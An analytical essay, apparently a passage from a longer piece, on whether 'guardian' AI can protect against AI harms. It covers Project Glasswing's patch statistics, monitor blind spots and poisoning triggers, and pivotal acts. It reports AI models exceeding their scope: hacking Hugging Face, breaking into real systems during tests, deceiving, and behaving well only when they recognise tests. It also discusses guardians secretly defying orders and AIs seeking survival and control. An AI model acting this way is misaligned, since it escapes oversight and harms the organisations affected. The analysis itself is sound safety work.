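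Shortening approval requires no advance in AI. A regulator can decide now which tests a grid guardian must pass, who will run them and who may approve its use in an emergency. Grid companies can sign contracts and prepare their equipment before the guardian exists. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended similar preparation and said that better interfaces and a trusted name could matter more than further work on the AI. This applies especially to tools that are already good enough but that institutions don't know how to use.

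To save six months, the regulator would do better to cut paperwork than checks. In the example with a two-year lag, the guardian has a 22 per cent chance of being in place before the shock. If proper checking leaves a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, the chance of having a working guardian in time is 95 per cent of 22 per cent, or about 21 per cent. Leaving out six months of checks would raise the chance of having a guardian in place in time to 26 per cent. But if it also raised the chance of a serious fault to 25 per cent, the chance of having a working one in time would fall to less than 20 per cent.

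### The need to defend every field

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader version of this approach called *defensive acceleration*, which means investing heavily in technologies that favour defence so that they keep ahead of the dangerous ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) was pessimistic about it because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and favour building the means to halt advanced AI worldwide.

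Their objection gets stronger when there are many fields to defend. An attacker can choose the weakest one, so a society that has secured its software may still be helpless against an engineered disease. If defenders have an 80 per cent chance of being ready in time in each of five fields, and the chances are independent, they have about a 33 per cent chance of being ready in all five. Each new ability may add another field to defend.

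Toner's proposals suggest a partial answer, since some defences cover many attacks at once and need no AI. Stockpiled masks can slow many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has anticipated. Antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses would also help, and a plan for restoring power after a cyberattack is useful whichever flaw the attackers used. Defenders can also act earlier, when their task is easier. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence without knowing how to cure the disease it would cause. Such measures won't stop every attacker, but they reduce the need to develop a separate defence against each weapon before it is used.

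Where attack remains much easier than defence, the world has to rely more on restrictions. A worldwide halt would also have to hold almost everywhere, and Barnett and Scher acknowledged that it would be difficult to implement. But training the most advanced models currently takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a small laboratory growing a virus. Toner thought controls on chips were much more realistic for slowing the most advanced AI than for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement. A halt could therefore keep new dangers from emerging, but it could not recall the models that people have already downloaded, so the world would still need defences against those.

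## Checking the estimate against software security in 2026

The nearest thing so far to a trial of a guardian AI began in April 2026 with Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good.

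Glasswing was more modest than the guardians many people hope for. People directed the model and decided what to do with its findings, and the aim was to prevent attacks, not to undo their damage. But its findings still had to be checked, the flaws repaired and the fixes installed before anyone was protected, and Anthropic published enough figures to show which steps took the most time.

### A head start for selected defenders

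Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

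By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

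On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also gained access. In October Anthropic moved the existing members into a wider programme for vetted security teams.

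In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. At least one such model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, arrived less than six months later. Counted from Glasswing's launch in April, the adaptation buffer was therefore about seven months.

### Counting the repairs

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what its models find in open-source software. Its best-known critic is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the totals at 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

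On those figures, the fix rate fell from 0.77 per cent of all findings to 0.57 per cent. VulnCheck also said that 7,349 of the findings had been made public by November. As a share of public findings, the fix rate was 3 per cent, down from 7.4 per cent in September, and Garrity considered the numbers damning.

He had misread some of the categories. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 37,966 findings include every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked them. Anthropic also had not published 7,349 flaws in full, because an entry in the ledger may contain little more than a date and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the description has not changed.

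Garrity had also warned in September that other people would find and repair flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. The worry was reasonable, since maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. He took the later rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,650, as confirmation, but Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings. The rise suggests that its models kept reporting the same bugs, which wasted people's time, but it doesn't show that anyone else found them first.

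Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries, along with 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn and 193 that it had yet to report. That leaves 5,083 that had reached the maintainers, and 217 fixes is 4.3 per cent of those.

VulnCheck's count of fixes is probably also too low. Anthropic (2026) also runs a dashboard, which listed 629 patched flaws on 2 November, nearly three times the ledger's figure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that VulnCheck used the smaller number. Some of the gap may come from the custom of waiting about 45 days after a patch to publish the details. But this delay can't explain all of it, because the dashboard already listed 421 patched flaws in early September, and the wait for those should have ended by late October.

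| Measured against | Number | 217 fixes in the ledger | 629 patches on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings, mostly unchecked | 37,966 | 0.57% | 1.7% |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The fairest of these rates is the 12.4 per cent of reported flaws that maintainers had patched, since they can only repair what they know about. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 in about two months, which contradicts VulnCheck's impression that repairs had almost stopped. Even so, at roughly 100 patches a month, the maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, or nearly two years if only half of them needed a repair.

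### Repairs outside the ledger

Cornelißen's more important objection to VulnCheck's verdict was that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports, and so omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

The private part of the project seems to be much larger than the open-source part. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the figures Anthropic announced in October: at least 129,000 verified flaws from the partners between April and July, and another 5,500 from open-source scans up to October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. The partners' figure came from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. On these numbers, the open-source scans produced about 4 per cent of the verified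 flaws, too small a share to judge the whole project by.

But 129,000 is the number of flaws that partners found. It doesn't show how many they fixed, so it can't settle an argument about repairs. The company that sells the model is also the one that released the figure.

Scattered evidence suggests companies repaired their own software quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Business customers using a weaker, publicly available model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as the dashboard listed for open-source projects after seven months. A company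 can tell its engineers to repair a flaw in its own code, but Anthropic can only report an open-source flaw to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. More than a third of Anthropic's reports also had to wait for an outside firm to check them first.

Even so, on 8 October Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company was judging its own project, and it had access to far more of the data than VulnCheck or Cornelißen did.

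### Where the time went

Most findings did not get past the checking stage. Anthropic sends some suspected flaws straight to maintainers and passes others to six outside security firms. The firms try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and report it to the maintainers if it is real. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17 per cent of the total. Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) listed just over 29,000 findings and about 6,000 reviews. Between the two counts, the models added almost 9,000 findings, while people reviewed only a few hundred more.

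The firms judged 6,009 findings to be real but had reported only 1,862 of them to the software's maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had also held many back for lack of capacity.

Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a service that sends reports without human review to maintainers who ask for them. This shortens Anthropic's queue by leaving the checking to the maintainers, who also have to write the fixes. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many can't.

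Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 of Anthropic's reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a verdict. In May he had spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and found one minor flaw among them. Specialists have examined curl very thoroughly over the years, so the results for other software may be better.

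Stenberg's experience is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 94.2 per cent for findings that proved real. That rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers see no need to fix. The models' severity ratings were also too high. Among flaws in the September ledger rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Overworked volunteers need these ratings to decide what to fix first, and the ratings don't help them if nine flaws in ten look urgent.

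Many maintainers were already short of time. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Most of the funding on offer was credits for AI models. The $100 million in credits at the launch was 25 times the cash donation, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later fund that added another $35 million in credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but somebody who knows the software still has to read it. The Atlantic Council noted more direct help, $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies to help maintainers sort and repair the flaws.

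Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80 per cent of them. He credited this to checking every finding and attaching a demonstration before sending it. He has an interest in saying so, and 120 flaws is a very small number, but the explanation is plausible. It also means that better reports take human time, which Anthropic lacked.

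A patch protects users only once they install it. Maintainers have released Anthropic's 629 patches, but the company warns that users may not have installed them widely. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in October that even flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's. This delay is more dangerous now that AI can turn a published patch into a working attack, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox.

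### Repairs that cause outages

Hurried patches can break things, so patching faster, the obvious response, carries a risk. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed this kind of patching for the National Security Agency's outage. One of five outages is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that rushed patching can cause an outage even at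 a highly skilled agency.

An invented example shows why such outages may become more common even if everyone behaves sensibly. A firm has an unpatched flaw that carries a 1 per cent chance each week of a $10 million break-in, an average cost of $100,000 a week. Installing the patch untested carries a 3 per cent chance of a $5 million outage, an average cost of $150,000. A week of testing cuts that chance to 0.5 per cent, or $25,000. Testing therefore saves an average of $125,000 in outages and adds $100,000 in break-ins, so it is narrowly worth doing. If AI makes a break-in three times as likely, the week of exposure costs $300,000 and the firm should install the patch at once, which raises its chance of an outage from 0.5 to 3 per cent.

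AI can write patches as well as find flaws, and many Glasswing partners use it to do so. The Hacker News pointed to work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. People therefore still have to review them, which adds work to what was already the slowest part of the process.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Limiting who receives a model does not prevent it from causing harm during its developer's own tests. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were working as agents in a test environment when they left it and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer, because the danger came directly from a leading laboratory.

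The company's investigators then tried American AI models, but the safeguards blocked their work, so they used a Chinese model instead. To reconstruct a break-in, an investigator has to examine the attacker's code and ask what it could do next. An attacker might well ask the same questions, so a safeguard based only on the question cannot easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Anthropic faces the same difficulty. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it described the safeguards on its public models as conservative and said that they block most cybersecurity work. The programme relaxes them for teams that Anthropic has vetted. The Hacker News reported that, on a set of 50 tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for users outside the programme and 46 for teams with the lowest level of access. At the next level they blocked none, and the model completed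 34. The same model could therefore be nearly useless or very helpful, depending on the user's access. A firm that applies for access only after a break-in will lose time when it most needs to act quickly. The investigators at Hugging Face found another model to use, but firms can't count on having an alternative.

### Attack and defence in software

Software is one of the fields where a guardian should eventually win. Defenders can inspect their own code, including parts that attackers never see, and search new code for flaws before anyone uses it. They can also copy each repair to every user. Anthropic expects these advantages to make software much safer in the long run, but in May it warned of a dangerous period in which AI finds flaws faster than people patch them.

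During that period attackers have the advantage, because they need only one way in. If defenders have closed 90 per cent of the flaws in a system and attackers find ten of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If defenders have closed 99 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. Incomplete repairs may therefore give much less protection than the number of patches suggests.

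An attack is much less likely to succeed if it has to get through several layers of defence. Mythos Preview took complete control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account, but it had to combine several flaws to do it. If an attack needs three flaws, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of having been patched, all three will still be open only one time in 1,000. The chance that at least one of ten such attacks succeeds is about 1 per cent. A firm that can't patch everything in time can still reduce its risk a lot by making sure that no single flaw gives an intruder access to everything.

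It is hard to tell whether attackers have used the period well. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic by November and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity saw this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders patched most of the others in time, which was Glasswing's purpose.

### Harms that nobody can patch

In Glasswing, the deployment lag depended mostly on who had to make the repair. It was weeks for Mozilla but could be years for the open-source projects. Suppose, in the simple model of the race, that the capability is already available and the average wait for the shock is three years. The chance of being protected in time is then 97 per cent with a lag of one month, and 31 per cent with a lag of three and a half years. Both groups benefited from the same AI model, so a better one would do little to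 close that gap unless it also reduced the human work.

Most other harms involve more of that work than software does. An engineer can run a faulty program, watch it crash and check that the repaired version doesn't. If the patch causes trouble, the engineer can usually restore the old version. A government cannot test a benefits reform on a copy of the country or return the economy to how it was last month. If a thousand clerks lose their jobs, no single fix will help them all, because each needs an employer who wants their particular skills.

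People also agree much more about software flaws than about social ones. The maintainer of a program almost always wants to close a security hole, even if it takes months. But a company that has replaced its call centre with AI may regard the job losses as a success and lobby against attempts to reverse them. After a seizure of power, the officials who would have to put things right may be the ones who benefited.

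The contrast is only partial, because parts of other fields also run on software. Overnight, a company that makes DNA to order could add a newly discovered danger to its screening system, and a payments firm could start holding suspicious transfers. Some institutions, such as central banks in a financial panic, can also act faster than the open-source volunteers did.

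## Testing whether the guardian itself can be trusted

A guardian that arrives in time can still do harm. An AI that can cut an intruder off from an electricity grid can also cut off the engineers who run it, and one that can restrain every dangerous AI in the world could also restrain everyone else. If its aims are wrong, it may be more dangerous than the systems it watches. Goertzel answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw in the AI Nanny soon after switching it on, when nobody could undo the mistake.

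### How hard a safe guardian is to build

If Muehlhauser and Salamon were right that a safe nanny needs most of the solutions that a friendly superintelligence needs, the nanny is no shortcut. Goertzel answered an even stronger complaint, that a nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI that improves itself, and called it wholly implausible. The dispute is easier to judge with the separate problems laid out:

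| Problem | Friendly superintelligence | AI Nanny | Guardrail that can only block actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating its aims precisely | For everything people value | For seven broad goals | For one safety rule at a time |
| Getting the machine to adopt those aims | Needed | Needed | Needed, but only for honest estimates of risk |
| Keeping the aims fixed while it redesigns itself | Needed | Mostly avoided | Avoided |
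| Checking a mind more capable than its checkers | Needed | Needed | Needed if it watches very capable agents |
| Correcting mistakes after launch | Very hard | Very hard | Easier, since its owner can remove it |

Goertzel has good reason to restrict self-redesign. An AI that rebuilds its own mind has to pass its goals to each new version, and a mistake in one version carries over to all the later ones. If each redesign had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goals, they would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving two redesigns but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100. An AI that doesn't redesign itself avoids most of that risk. But Goertzel's nanny could still change slowly, because its inhibition covers only rapid changes to its intelligence. If it became 5 per cent more capable each year, it would be about 17,000 times as capable after 200 years. A cap on the total change would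 prevent this, but it might leave the nanny unable to understand technologies that people invent in its second century.

He also argued that nobody can be sure how something massively more intelligent than its makers will behave, which is true of the nanny too. In his comparison with a person supervising a room full of chimps, the chimps could not check that person's intentions.

Goertzel saw no reason for the nanny to turn selfish, since power corrupts people because of human psychology. An AI that aims to protect people has no motive to change that aim, because it would then protect them less well. This step also holds, but an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have the same reason to keep it and to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

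An AI can have reason to seek power even without rivals, contrary to what Goertzel assumed. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) reported a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, who expected any smart AI agent to very quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. A guardian AI would have reason to pursue both, because it can't protect people once somebody has switched it off and can protect them better with more resources.

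Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore seem right about a nanny that nobody can overrule. Its makers avoid one very hard problem but must still get its aims right at the first attempt. Their claim is too strong for less powerful guardians. A guardrail such as Bengio's Scientist AI needs no theory of everything people value, and its owner can remove it if it judges badly. The difficulty of making a guardian trustworthy depends at least as much on its power, and whether people can take that power back, as on its intelligence.

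### What "benevolent" could mean

Suppose a guardian monitors the AI that sets drug doses in a hospital, and the director tells the guardian to stop because its false alarms are delaying treatment. If benevolence means obeying its operators, the guardian stops. If it means following written principles, a rule against leaving a dosing system unmonitored would make the guardian continue, even if the director is right about the delays. If it means caring about the patients, the guardian decides for itself what is best for them. It might stop, argue, or pretend to stop and keep monitoring in secret.

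Obedience is the easiest of these to test, since a tester can give the guardian an order and see whether it complies. But an obedient guardian is only as good as the people who command it, and it would serve a president who had seized power as readily as an elected one.

Outsiders can read and debate written principles before anyone turns the machine on, but it is hard to make the machine behave as the principles intend. For example, one of the nanny's goals is to help abolish involuntary death. A climber who falls did not choose to die, so the nanny might conclude that it should ban mountaineering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, noted that developers still find it difficult to specify what they want precisely enough for a model to do it reliably across the range of real uses. The human ratings used in training can also be inconsistent or systematically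 wrong, so a model may learn what the raters like even where that differs from what the principle meant.

Care could guide a guardian in cases that no rule covers, including orders a decent person would refuse, but it is also the hardest approach to verify. The guardian that went on watching in secret would look obedient in every test the director could run. A developer could combine all these approaches but would then have to decide which prevails when they conflict.

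### Hinton's maternal instincts

In the August 2025 Las Vegas talk that Rogelberg reported, Hinton said developers should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts". He said a baby controlling its mother is the only model people have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected most AIs with these instincts to want to keep them, because they would not want people to die.

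The idea is attractive because a machine that cared about people would not need to be confined, whereas most plans for controlling a superintelligence require people to outwit it, or at least to confine it so that it cannot escape. Hinton's reason for expecting the care to last is also sound as far as it goes, and it is similar to Goertzel's argument that an AI would keep its original goals.

But the argument assumes that the machine already cares, and nobody knows how to make it care. A mother's attachment to her child evolved over a long time. Developers can reward a model for answers that sound caring, but that is not the same as making it care. Many users grew fond of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because it flattered them, and some of them came to harm.

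The comparison with a baby also implies less human control over AI than Hinton suggests. A baby can get its mother to feed it by crying, but she decides where it lives and what it may touch. Most children grow up and make those decisions themselves. People under an AI that kept getting more capable might never be able to, and it could go on overruling them for their own good. Mothers also tend to put their own children first. An AI that felt maternal towards the citizens of one country might treat everyone else as a threat to them.

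Hinton said *most* AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct. Everyone else's safety would then depend on whether those AIs could restrain the few that lost it, so his proposal also needs something like a net of AIs. It describes a good outcome more fully than how to reach it, and a developer could not use it as evidence that a guardian is safe.

### Shared blind spots

Someone who can't be sure of one guardian might install several and let them check one another. How well this works depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a firm has ten monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss a given harmful action with probability 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If they all miss the same actions, the ten together still miss 10 per cent.

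Real monitors fall somewhere in between. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of all harmful actions, made up of 1 per cent that are of a kind no monitor can recognise and 9 per cent that it misses independently of the others.

| Number of monitors | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, 1% of actions invisible to all | All miss it, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
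| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

Even a small shared blind spot makes the fourth and later monitors almost worthless, and they can still block harmless actions. If each monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of these, independently of the others, and any monitor can block an action, ten monitors together block nearly 10 per cent.

Monitors are likely to share blind spots when developers train them on similar text by similar methods, and more so when they are copies of one model. Nagaraj and Lee worried about this problem at banks, but it is worse for a guardian, because the system it watches may be another copy of the same model. An attacker can also create a shared blind spot. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cited research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave whenever a particular phrase appeared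 in its input. If several developers collected the same documents from the web, the phrase could make both the guardian and the system it watches misbehave.

A buyer can partly measure how much two monitors' failures overlap by giving both the same 1,000 harmful cases. If each misses 100 and their errors are independent, they should both miss about ten of the same cases. If they both miss the same 60, the second monitor catches only 40 of the 100 cases the first misses, instead of about 90. The test overstates the protection if a clever opponent is looking for cases that both monitors miss.

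Anthropic's search for its own models' misconduct shows how hard it is to know what a checker has missed. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, chosen with the help of an AI agent, and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the agent had overlooked a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across them while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

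That is only partly reassuring. A reviewer that misses 10 per cent of incidents would find all four about 66 per cent of the time, and one that misses half would do so about 6 per cent of the time. The result therefore makes a very poor scan unlikely, but a scan that misses a fair share of incidents could still have produced it. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, and may share some of their blind spots. People found the missing transcripts while looking through the records for a different reason.

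### When every monitor leaves it to another

A group of AIs could also fail if every member notices a problem but leaves it to another to act. Suppose a monitor working alone reports 95 per cent of the problems it notices. When ten monitors notice the same problem, each relies on the others to report it, and so reports it only 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, which makes the group less reliable than the single monitor.

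The danger matters most for a group of AIs that police one another, since the group protects nobody unless some member acts. Making one member responsible for raising the alarm might help, but the group would then depend on a single member, which it was meant to avoid. If that member is faulty, the others may check even less than they would have without it. A separate monitor may work better for some tasks. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found that monitoring the messages between agents was an effective defence against a corrupted agent.

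### Recent tests of the leading models

A guardian would probably come from one of the leading laboratories, so the evidence about their current models matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They relied much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

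A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is probably also too weak to stop one, so the reason that reassured METR would not apply to a powerful guardian.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can find weak arguments but may miss facts that the company left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

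In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had a severe misalignment that the company didn't know about and that affected their behaviour generally. If they did have one, it thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm. The second estimate would matter a great deal for a guardian with far more power. Anthropic's assessment has become less favourable as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had put the risk from the models of that summer at very low, though not fully negligible.

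In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

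It is encouraging that the tests caught the problem and that OpenAI gave up a launch because of it. But this model was less trustworthy than earlier ones, while people who expect a later AI to put things right usually assume it will be more trustworthy. Its faults would be especially serious in a guardian, which has to use dangerous powers only when authorised and report truthfully how it used them.

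Passing such tests means less if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's risk assessment listed, among its limitations, that its models might recognise evaluations more often than the company believed.

A guardian that can recognise tests may do much better in them than in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in one real situation in ten, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests. Its chance of passing 100 tests in a row would be about 13 per cent, compared with about one in 38,000 if it recognised none of them.

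More realistic tests are one remedy, but they can hurt people. In the summer of 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

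Developers had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for these runs, so the system differed somewhat from the one ordinary users get. But a guardian that has to break into a hostile AI's computers would also need those safeguards off, so the tests may be a better guide to its behaviour than ordinary use is.

Even when everyone knows what a model did, they may disagree about why. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint about the letter. The company later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explanation has some force for the four incidents that Anthropic itself found, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.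 It fits AISI's tests less well, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She thought the science was not yet advanced enough to justify talk of auditing and verifying safety.

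A guardian with good aims can also be made to serve an attacker. A hostile AI could hide instructions in a file that the guardian has to read, which is called prompt injection. For models released up to July 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 99.9 per cent of the time. Newer models may resist better, but a guardian running continuously would face far more than 100 attempts.

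### Evidence to ask for at each level of power

Goertzel thought it important to learn how a nanny behaved before giving it too much power, and the same applies to smaller guardians. Each level below also requires the evidence for all earlier levels. A decision-maker should ask for new tests after every update, because a new version can be less trustworthy than the old one.

1. Watching and reporting. Ask how the guardian did on harmful cases that its developers had never seen. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such cases, a tester needs to see it catch about 300 in a row. Ask also how often it raises false alarms, and how many cases both it and the existing monitors missed. A firm can gather all of this now.
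2. Blocking single actions. Ask for a trial lasting several months in which the guardian records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Ask for results from attackers who had hundreds of attempts at fooling it, and for a demonstration that a person can quickly release an action it has blocked by mistake.
3. Shutting down other systems. Ask for tests in which operators order the guardian to stop halfway through a task, including some in which stopping would let harm happen. Ask for every known case in which it exceeded its authority. Outside reviewers should see the original records as well as the developer's account of them, and should be free to publish without the developer's consent.
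4. Replacing a system or repairing damage. This work can involve thousands of changes over many weeks. Ask for backups that the guardian can't reach, a log that it can't edit, and a fixed period in which people can reverse each change. Somebody should regularly compare the log with what the guardian reported.
5. Power that nobody could take back, such as the AI Nanny would have. No record of good behaviour is enough here, because a guardian that recognised its tests could behave well until it had the power. The decision-maker would need a reliable way to establish its aims without relying on how it behaves under test. Nobody has one yet, so the answer for now should be no.

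## Choosing who builds, directs and can dismiss the guardian

A guardian that passes every test still needs people to build it, give it orders and dismiss it if it goes wrong. In the boldest plans, a single company does all of this. It builds the first aligned superintelligence and uses it against everybody else's AI without asking them.

### Whether one developer may act alone

Such a step would be a pivotal act. The standard example is destroying the world's GPUs, the specialised chips that developers use to train AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's reasoning that an AI too weak to do any harm would also be too weak to stop every other laboratory. He argued that publishing clever AI-written arguments would not keep a careless company from destroying the world six months later, but burning its chips would. In a comment on Critch's essay, Yudkowsky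 explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

Critch agreed that anything so powerful is dangerous, and concluded that no single party should plan it. His earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), describes how the plan would affect a company long before it had the AI. Its staff would have to be willing to hack competitors, wreck their hardware or threaten them, and other institutions would not want to work with such people. Employees change jobs, so rivals would hear of the plan, fear for their property and physical safety, and race to get a decisive AI first. Once the company had the technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anybody could stop them. Critch later added that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such developers might leave with a thumb drive and turn the AI on the company.

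He also argued that the first company to build a safe AI doesn't necessarily have to destroy other companies' hardware to protect people from an unsafe AI built later. The company will probably develop lesser abilities first, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch accepted that humanity should have tools for shutting down runaway AI, such as devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but he did not want AI companies to plan them. He preferred a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each build and install part of the protection.

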